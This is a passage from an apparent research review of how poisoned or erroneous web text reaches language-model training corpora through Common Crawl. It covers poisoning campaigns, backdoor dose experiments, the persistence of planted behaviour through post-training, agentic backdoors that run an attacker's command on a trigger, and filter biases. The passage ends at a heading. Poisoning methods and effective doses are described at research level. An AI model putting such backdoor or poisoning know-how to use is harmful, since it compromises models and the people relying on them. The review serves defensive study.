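Automatically placed advertisements also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, so the team ran the same analysis on them. Ad networks fill the space with a script that runs when a browser opens the page, but Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Among more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad. Every corpus built from Common Crawl has this unintended protection. A crawler that runs scripts would collect little more advertiser text. When the team reloaded 10,000 pages with scripts on, most of the ads appeared in sealed frames that a crawler can't read as part of the page, and advertisers had written none of the text outside those frames.

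### One campaign, two corpora

The table ends with about 250 planted documents, the target Graf and colleagues chose because earlier experiments had found that number enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If each page tried has probability p of adding a planted document to the corpus, a campaign has to try about n/p pages to plant n documents. With p = 0.0013, planting 250 takes about 190,000 pages. The team gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages to allow for a lower probability, and thinks automated commenting could reach that many. However, the 190,000 are random pages, and only about 6,500 of them have comment sections.

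Suppose another developer builds a corpus from the same snapshot. Its filters are different but about equally strict, so it also keeps 5.5% of the 4,645 pages that have a planted comment in the extracted text. How many of these pages are in both corpora?

If both sets of filters choose the same pages, the corpora share all 255. If they choose independently, the overlap is only

0.055 × 0.055 × 4,645 ≈ 14

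documents. Each corpus still contains about 255 planted documents in both cases. The number in a corpus depends on how many planted pages were available and how strict that corpus's own filters are. What another developer kept makes no difference.

Page-level overlap is therefore a misleading guide to this kind of risk. When two corpora share few pages, a single bad page will probably miss at least one of them. But low overlap gives almost no protection against a campaign spread over thousands of pages, because different pages from the campaign can end up in each corpus. This only requires the developers to draw on the same source, in this case comment sections that Common Crawl visits.

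If pages passed or failed the filters independently, the number of planted documents in each corpus would usually be within about 30 of the average. The actual spread would be wider because pages on the same site share a layout and tend to pass or fail together. Differences between developers matter more than chance. A developer whose filters are twice as strict would have about 125 planted documents, and one that strips out comments before training would have almost none.

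This calculation covers only whether models are exposed to the same text, not whether that exposure makes them fail in the same way. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text of this kind and found that the models' preferences shifted, though later instruction training removed much of the shift.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is an attempt to damage many models at once. Futurism reported its launch in January 2026. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to one member, they work for major American AI companies. Participating website owners pass requests from AI crawlers to a central service, which generates text and code containing deliberate mistakes.

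Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the project's output from the service to the archive. They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, and three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one error in 68% of the sample. One fluent baseball report, for example, was about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. Six language models were much worse at spotting the errors. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the human checkers scored 0.92 with one another. A developer who used a similar model to screen web pages for errors would probably miss many of these.

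Some of this material is in Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues searched the archive's index for web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents from three addresses. The documents came from Poison Fountain and from crawler tarpits, which are programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers also found one such page in FineWeb, a widely used public corpus. It came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, which Common Crawl had visited in early 2025. At least one page from a deployed anti-AI tool has therefore passed through every stage of FineWeb's processing.

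A single page among the billions in FineWeb is very unlikely to have any effect. Even the 564 documents are hard to compare with the 250 in the backdoor experiments. Those 250 all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's mistakes vary from page to page and the tarpit pages are mostly gibberish. Far more text like that might slightly reduce a model's general accuracy, but it wouldn't train several models to give the same false answer.

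Filters may not stop a larger campaign. Zhang and colleagues put the project's code through the published filters for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. This was only a simulation, because StarCoder2's developers collect code from repositories, not web pages. Public filters for web text let through only 16.4% of tarpit output in the form the programs normally serve, but this result depended heavily on superficial formatting. Like FineWeb's filters, these check whether a document looks like normal text or code, and Poison Fountain's output does.

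The campaign seems small. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author on its Reddit forum. Reddit users disagree about whether such tools work. Of 43 discussions with testable claims about poisoning services and tarpits, users in 11 said the output would get past training-data filters, and users in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

Any developer who downloaded the same snapshots had the same 564 documents before filtering, though the European summaries don't reveal which developers those were.

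### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger operation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

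A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit in which chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had worded some of them to get around safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

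On April 22, 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked from both Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions per chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot, but only four of those answers used the citation to support a false claim.

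The Pravda citations appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions about subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search turns up little except poor sources. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

That argument works well against the idea that the network has broadly captured chatbots, but less well against the idea that it has any influence. A flood of mass-produced articles would have the most effect on poorly covered topics. The researchers doubt that the network targets these data voids, because its sites mass-translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets have covered it. The intention matters little for shared exposure, because several companies' chatbots can find the same false version of a story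 if only Pravda sites cover it. The study is also small, as the researchers say, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

### Search results and training data

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its model learned the claim in training, or because a search tool fetched a page containing it. Both NewsGuard's audit and the academic reply are weak evidence about training, because the chatbots they tested could search the web. A citation shows that the chatbot found the page while answering, but not whether the page was also in the model's training data.

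Chatbots can pick up planted text through web search as well as through training data, and the two are easy to confuse. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating it. Companies don't retrain their models overnight, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web. Text found by search has an effect almost immediately, but only while search engines keep returning the page. Text that gets into a snapshot takes months or years to reach a model, and deleting the original page doesn't remove it from the snapshot or from a model trained on it.

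There is little direct evidence about the training route. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains linked to the network, and reports that the domains that turned up changed clearly over time. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, almost half of them in the Russian edition. A link doesn't put the article's text into Wikipedia, but it can lend the site credibility, and it might make Common Crawl more likely to visit, since the crawler prioritises domains that others link to. These findings concern what goes into a corpus before any filtering.

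Only one of these investigations, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), traced text into a model. It found that Common Crawl contained material from the Pravda network, the Russian state broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, the investigators also got a major open-weight model to reproduce the material almost word for word. This is much stronger evidence than a citation, because a model that reproduces a long passage without searching must have seen it, or a close copy, in training.

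DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The evidence supports this in the sense that propaganda has reached the archive and at least one model has memorised some of it. The evidence is weaker on whether the propaganda affects the answers ordinary users get, because someone who already knows a passage can often prompt a model to reproduce it even if the model would never do so otherwise. RT's articles also appear on many other websites, so the model may have learned the text from a copy unconnected to the Pravda network. The result also concerns only one model. To show that a campaign had reached several models through their training data, researchers would have to run the same test on models from different companies, with web search turned off, and find the same planted claims in more than one.

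## How much poisoned text changes a model, and does the change last?

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, and some backdoors survive post-training. Poisoned text also easily changes the opinions a newly pretrained model expresses, but in the most recent test, ordinary post-training removed most of the change. No one has published a test on models as large as today's strongest.

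Whether a large corpus protects a model depends on whether an attacker needs to supply a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. If the attacker needs 0.1% of a corpus the size of FineWeb, that is 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of 1,700 tokens each. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, as in the estimate for planted comments, the attacker would have to try about seven billion pages, three times as many as Common Crawl collects in a month. A campaign of realistic size might then damage a small research model but not a flagship. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus gives no protection, and one campaign could affect both models.

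### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share is what matters. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb, so the largest corpus had 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

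The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Researchers can check for this without first turning the model into an assistant. The team measured the output's perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability a language model gives to a typical token in a text, so gibberish scores very high. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

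The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The result was about the same even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would roughly offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

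The same pattern held for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The team resumed training a public 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and the team got similar results with OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

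Souly and colleagues arrived at the figure of 250 poisoned documents by testing only a few narrow behaviours, and they didn't put the poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned documents through the training data. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments in the inclusion estimate averaged 38 words, so an attacker limited to short comments might need many more than 250.

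### When dilution protects a model

Dilution protects against some effects. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens from DCLM. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, each repeated up to 256 times, and checked what the models had memorised. For the same number of repetitions, passages were harder to recover from models trained on the larger corpus. In a separate set of runs, models could forget passages that appeared only early in training.

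One likely reason for the difference is that every poisoned document teaches the same short backdoor rule, while a model has to store a memorised passage word by word. If so, propaganda that a model can recite, like the material DFRLab recovered, probably appeared many times in its training data.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, some of which failed to produce a backdoor. Adding clean examples with the same task and format made the same poisoned examples produce one reliably. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the bad behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task in general, and the clean ones show that it goes with the trigger. Because the experiments used fine-tuning, they don't show that the same thing happens in pretraining, but they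 do show that judging documents one at a time, as filters for web corpora mostly do, can underestimate what a dataset teaches.

#### The scaling theory

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study dilution mathematically. They look at how much poison lowers a model's general quality on clean text, and not at whether a backdoor works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the tokens and Δ the relative rise in perplexity compared with an identical model trained on clean data. In their training runs, on models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage roughly followed

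Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C is a constant and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison thins out. Halving the share halves the damage if a = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a = 2, but leaves about 71% of it if a = ½.

The measured exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. This is surprising because a smooth learning problem should give a = 2. A model trained to the optimum on clean text is at a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero. A little poison therefore shifts its weights in proportion to ε but raises its error only in proportion to ε². A fractional exponent implies that the learning problem is not smooth.

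Halder and colleagues propose that the fractional exponent comes from a heavy tail, meaning that much of what a model can learn comes from rare, extreme examples. Limiting how much any single example can affect the model reduces the influence of poison but also discards some of what the model could learn from those rare examples. The best limit balances these two effects and shifts as the share of poison changes, which produces the fractional exponent.

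They solve this exactly for a simplified learner with P parameters and D training examples. A number q describes the tail: the chance that an example exceeds size t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is small. If P and D grow together, so that each parameter has only a few clean examples, the damage follows

Δ ∝ ε^(q/(q + 2))

If every parameter has plenty of clean examples, it follows

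Δ ∝ ε^(2 − 2/q)

For q = 2, the exponent on ε is ½ when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. If an attacker plants n examples in a corpus of size D, then ε = n/D. If the corpus grows a hundredfold while n stays the same, the damage falls tenfold when clean examples are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful.

Neither formula gives a fixed count. To cause the same loss of general quality, an attacker must supply a constant share of the training data, unless C grows fast enough to compensate. C rose with model size in the training runs, but so did a, and a larger a makes dilution more effective.

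The reasoning behind the formulas suggests when a fixed number of poisoned examples could be enough, although Halder and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves. When clean examples are scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects, because there is little clean data to counteract it. When clean examples are plentiful, the poison's influence on each parameter shrinks as its share of the data shrinks. A backdoor with an odd trigger resembles the first case, since the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, however large the corpus. Thousands of accurate pages counteract a false claim about a well-known subject, so the claim's share of the data should matter more. On this reading, topics that only Pravda sites cover would also be vulnerable to a small, fixed amount of text.

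This analogy is untested. The exact results apply to the simplified learner, and Halder and colleagues need further assumptions to connect them to language models. They also used larger shares of poisoned data than the backdoor experiments did, and they warn that the measured law may not hold for arbitrarily small shares.

### What post-training removes

The public uses models that have been through post-training, so a change that disappears at that stage does little harm. Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first test of whether poison from pretraining lasts through post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who traced Poison Fountain.) They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of the full training run of the models they were copying, and poisoned 0.1%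 of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers and gave them preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

The researchers tried four kinds of poisoning. Three used a trigger that was supposed to make the model produce gibberish, reveal private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was supposed to make the model favour one product over another or believe a false fact.

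After post-training, the gibberish effect lasted best, with gibberish appearing in up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger. Under a hand-written attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters revealed more of their private instructions than clean models did. The planted preferences and false facts also survived. The backdoor for harmful requests was the exception, with no measurable effect on safety.

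The team then reduced the dose of the gibberish poison. It still clearly worked at 0.001% of the corpus (one million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues later found a threshold in the same range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). The two studies used different documents, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that for this simple behaviour, the dose that survives post-training isn't much larger than the dose that works before it.

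*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, which made models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training switched it off. Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it makes sense that it would weaken this kind of backdoor. But it contains no examples with the gibberish trigger, so it doesn't teach models to ignore that trigger.

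#### Planted opinions

Graf and colleagues tested planted opinions on five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter from the web part of Dolma 3. The planted text presented one car maker, one aircraft maker and one vaccine maker as better than a rival. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 51% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference.

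Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the pretrained models' preference for the promoted company by 19 to 21 points, regardless of model size. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift. The two largest kept less than 15%, leaving shifts of 0.9 and 2.6 points.

The experiment also allows a comparison by number of planted tokens, since a small model's corpus with a high poison share can contain as many as a large model's corpus with a low one. The token counts in this table are the poison share multiplied by the approximate size of the corpus.

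| Parameters | Poison share | Planted tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points |
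| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Before fine-tuning, models with similar numbers of planted tokens shifted by similar amounts, even though one model's corpus was 11 times larger than the other's. This suggests that the effect of planted opinions also depends more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the corpus, at least among small models. The match is only approximate, since the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest model shifted by 11.2 points with 520,000. The effect also levels off at about 20 points, so the runs with the most poison can't be used to tell whether number or share matters more.

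After fine-tuning, the shift depends much more on model size. A less conspicuous form of planted text, with no labels marking it as a question and answer or as a conversation, shifted the pretrained models almost as much, by 17 to 20 points, but had no clear effect on the two largest models after fine-tuning (+0.1 and −0.3 points). With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of a point or two may be noise.

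The experiment probably makes real campaigns look easier than they are in one respect. Each run drew its poisoned text from only 40 short passages, so the largest model must have processed each passage thousands of times. Deduplication would remove many exact copies from a real corpus, so an attacker would have to write varied text.

These results disagree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of similar and larger size. It isn't clear which of several differences between the experiments explains this. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 comparisons, half of them factual, and used older, smaller post-training datasets. Graf and colleagues used part of the newer dataset that the Allen Institute made for Olmo 3, and trained on it twice. If post-training explains the disagreement, the same planted opinion could survive in one company's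 model and disappear from another's.

### Backdoors that survive

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour on AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, gave them clean preference training, and finally trained them by trial and error on command-line tasks.

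The backdoor survived all three stages. In one version, the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up in normal use without any further action by the attacker. With this trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, so the later stages of post-training barely changed it. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

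The more effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing and stated the rule as a fact. Documents that imitated conversations were much less effective, perhaps because clean post-training replaces a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out, because they don't look like transcripts.

At 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than in the gibberish experiments. When the team cut this to 2,500 for the rare-string version, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This result comes from a single run, and results varied a lot between runs. But 2,500 is ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, so the 250-document figure doesn't carry over to more complex behaviours.

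Larger models kept less of a planted opinion in the experiment by Graf and colleagues but more of a backdoor in this one. This may be because post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which teach a model a new way to respond to requests for advice. A backdoor affects only inputs that post-training rarely or never includes, so the model can become a better assistant without losing it. If that is right, backdoors are the more serious shared vulnerability. An attacker needs less text to plant a simple one, and different companies' post-training may leave it intact in several models at once. A planted opinion is more likely to fade, though how much depends on the company.

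But Hu and colleagues' three models had failure rates ranging from 13% to 93%, even though they had the same amount of poison from the same source and went through the same post-training. The all-or-nothing shared cause in the beta-factor formula doesn't fit this case. The experiment also can't show how much rates would differ between companies, because only one team did the post-training.

### Larger models

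In 2024, Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs to find out when such attacks work and why they last. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English models whose developers did this. The models have 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. Each trained on 2 trillion to 4 trillion tokens, up to 15 times as many as the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, which had worked on that study, supplied the poisoned data.

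The developers planted two triggers, one to make the model switch from English to French and the other to German. They used 25,600 poisoned documents for each trigger, and each document appeared only once in training. They then tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents. The French one worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest, and the German results were nearly the same. Training on trillions of tokens of other text did not remove the backdoor.

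This doesn't confirm the figure of 250 documents, since the developers used about 100 times as many for each trigger and didn't try smaller numbers. They also report no test of the triggers after post-training. They planted 130 made-up facts in the same corpus, which would be a useful test of misinformation at this scale, but left the analysis for later work.

The strongest closed models far exceed the scale of these experiments. OpenAI and Google report in their European summaries that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. In a corpus of that size, 250 of their poisoned documents would make up about one token in 24 million. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in all their experiments and showed no sign of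 levelling off, but they say confirming this would take much larger pretraining runs than theirs.

Developers of large models also increasingly add an intermediate stage after pretraining that gives extra weight to high-quality data. No one knows how this stage changes the effect of poisoned text. It could weaken the effect if the developer leaves the planted text out, or strengthen it if the text is good enough to be selected.

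## How do ordinary errors and biases on the web reach many models?

Ordinary mistakes reach models by the same route as planted text, because neither Common Crawl nor the usual filters check why somebody wrote a page. In at least one case, models from two rival companies learned the same piece of nonsense that nobody had planted. Persistent biases in what the crawler collects and the filters keep are harder to notice but affect far more text.

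### Vegetative electron microscopy

No technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to photograph very small things. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two scanned papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages have two columns, and the text-recognition software read straight across the gap between them. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces a 1959 page on which "vegetative", from a sentence about cell walls, sits directly opposite "electron microscopy".

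The phrase appeared again in 2017 and 2019, in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so these were probably translation errors unrelated to the old scans. In 2022 a Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent research noticed the phrase in another paper and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer with the same hobby. Magazinov suggested that an AI model had picked it up from the 1959 page. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

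Snoswell and colleagues tested this idea by having several models continue snippets of the 1950s papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. With one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all used the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also repeated it.

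The researchers compared the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3 was the first of the three to include Common Crawl in its training data. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, the team could make this comparison only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

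This inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. GPT-3 was also trained on two collections of books that OpenAI never identified. It has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it may have memorised a rare phrase that a smaller model would have missed. Common Crawl mostly skips PDFs, so the garbled text must have been on an ordinary web page to get in, and the researchers don't identify one. *Incident 1044*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, describes Common Crawl as only "possibly" responsible. Claude 3.5's source is even less certain, because the Iranian papers and others that used the phrase were online before Anthropic released the model.

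As with the propaganda that DFRLab recovered, the results show that the models had memorised the phrase, but not that they would use it when asked for help with a methods section. Magazinov suspects that some of the later papers came from one network of fraudsters who plagiarised machine-written text. If so, a few bad outputs could account for many of the 22 papers.

Still, this is evidence of shared failure as well as shared exposure, because models from two companies completed the same sentences with the same nonsense phrase. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models, or any version of it on open-weight models. Open-data models would be the most useful to test, since their published training data could show which page the phrase came from.

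The phrase is hard to remove because a filter that dropped every page containing it would also drop the articles explaining that it is wrong. Elsevier initially defended the phrase, telling Retraction Watch that an editor was "content" with it as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, and only later issued a correction. A keyword filter also works only on errors that somebody has already found. This error did little harm, but Shing-hon Lau, who manages an AI security team at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that a similar persistent error in computer code could put the same vulnerability into everything a model helped to write.

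### What the crawler covers badly

A skew in the data affects a model's knowledge of whole regions and languages, whereas a false phrase is a single error. This table uses Common Crawl's published statistics to show the percentage of its pages with each kind of web address ending. Many of these endings belong to a country.

| Address ending | 2012 | 2013 | 2017 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
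| .com and .net | 61.3 | 76.4 | 60.8 | 45.0 |
| European | 22.8 | 6.0 | 21.5 | 29.7 |
| Asian | 2.8 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| South American | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| African | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Germany's .de now accounts for 4.4% of pages, about seven times as many as all the African domain endings combined. These figures understate every region's share, because a site in Lagos or Mumbai can use a .com address, which doesn't show where the site is.

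The European share fell by almost three-quarters between 2012 and 2013. The European web obviously did not shrink that much, so the crawler's choice of pages must have changed. Baack reports that Common Crawl once depended largely on lists of addresses donated by other companies, including a search engine start-up called blekko, and that it switched to its present ranking by links in 2017. Snapshots from 2013 to 2015 therefore have a much larger share of .com pages than those from 2012 or from 2017 onwards. FineWeb includes these snapshots, so models trained on it learn from a sample of the web in those years that partly reflects the donated lists.

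Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of Common Crawl's counts for August 2026, lists 122 language codes that each have less than 0.1% of the pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. In a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages, those shares would be about 280,000 pages in Gujarati and 100,000 in Amharic, before any filtering.

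Even these counts are unreliable, because they depend on software that guesses each page's language. Common Crawl and its partners built a test of such software from 373,230 hand-labelled lines of web text in 109 language varieties. According to Common Crawl (2026), the best of eight systems scored only 60 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed lines and wrong labels. A multilingual corpus built with one of these systems will lose some of the little text the crawler found in a small language and mix in text from other languages.

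Common Crawl has tried to correct the imbalance. In December 2024 it began the Web Languages Project, which invites speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses for the crawler to visit. Skrenta's (2026) second-quarter update, *Common Crawl Foundation*, describes further work on languages that large web datasets often overlook.

Ranking by links makes Common Crawl less likely to select sites that few others link to, which Baack thinks works against communities already marginal online. Until March 2025, Common Crawl also cut pages off at one mebibyte, a limit it has since raised to five. Every corpus made from the older snapshots is missing the ends of the same very long pages.

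### Skews that filters add

Developers then filter the crawl, which introduces further skews. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured how seven published filters affect mentions of different groups of people. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from an August 2024 snapshot and used the public database Wikidata to sort the people named in them by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

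| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Word list, hate speech | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

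Stranisci and Hardmeier correctly conclude that filters meant to reduce harm make women less visible in training data, but the effect is small. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The harm filter with the largest effect, a list of sexual words, lowered that to 21.2%. The Reddit-based quality classifier raised the share from 21.5% to 24.7% because it removed more mentions of men. Women would be slightly more visible in a corpus filtered with both than in the raw crawl.

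The average doesn't show what kind of text about women disappears. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered sample. The study removed single sentences, whereas C4 dropped every page that contained a word on its list, so the list's real effect was probably larger. Baack notes that the list also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

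Models are more likely to share these skews if their developers chose the same filter. One of the toxicity classifiers flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. Two companies with different harm filters may therefore remove different sentences, even if both remove more sentences about women.

Quality classifiers remove much more text, and they favor a certain style as well as substance. Common Crawl's account of a 2026 conference describes a paper in which pages were rewritten in the format of a Wikipedia article and scored with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Changing the format alone reversed the classifier's decision on about 7% of the pages.

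#### Leaked exam questions

The same preference gives an advantage to exam questions, which developers use to measure their models. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have learned them in training, and its score will then be too high. Researchers call this contamination. *Gaperon* mixed 35 benchmark questions and their solutions into 99,965 pages from FineWeb and ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

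DCLM's classifier put every question from two of the three benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them highly. Both classifiers learned to favour explanations, and solved exam questions closely resemble explanations. A developer who kept only the top 5% of pages would keep all of those questions, making them 20 times as common in the finished corpus. DCLM's own filter keeps about a tenth of its pool, so it makes them about 10 times as common.

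The team's own classifier, trained using a Llama model to select for general accuracy and clarity, did not favour the questions much. This kind of contamination therefore results from the qualities a developer trains the classifier to select for, which the developer can change without changing the source.

The leak seems to affect benchmark scores. The Gaperon team found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the corpus of OLMo 2, an open-data model that used DCLM's text, compared with 1% for its predecessor. One educational website had published a large part of the electrical engineering questions with their answers. Ten models, including ones from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, all scored 4 to 9 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. The team cautions that the matched questions may just be easier. But if leaks explain part of the gap, they have inflated the scores of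 models from several developers, and a buyer who compares those scores will overrate all of them.

### Text that models wrote

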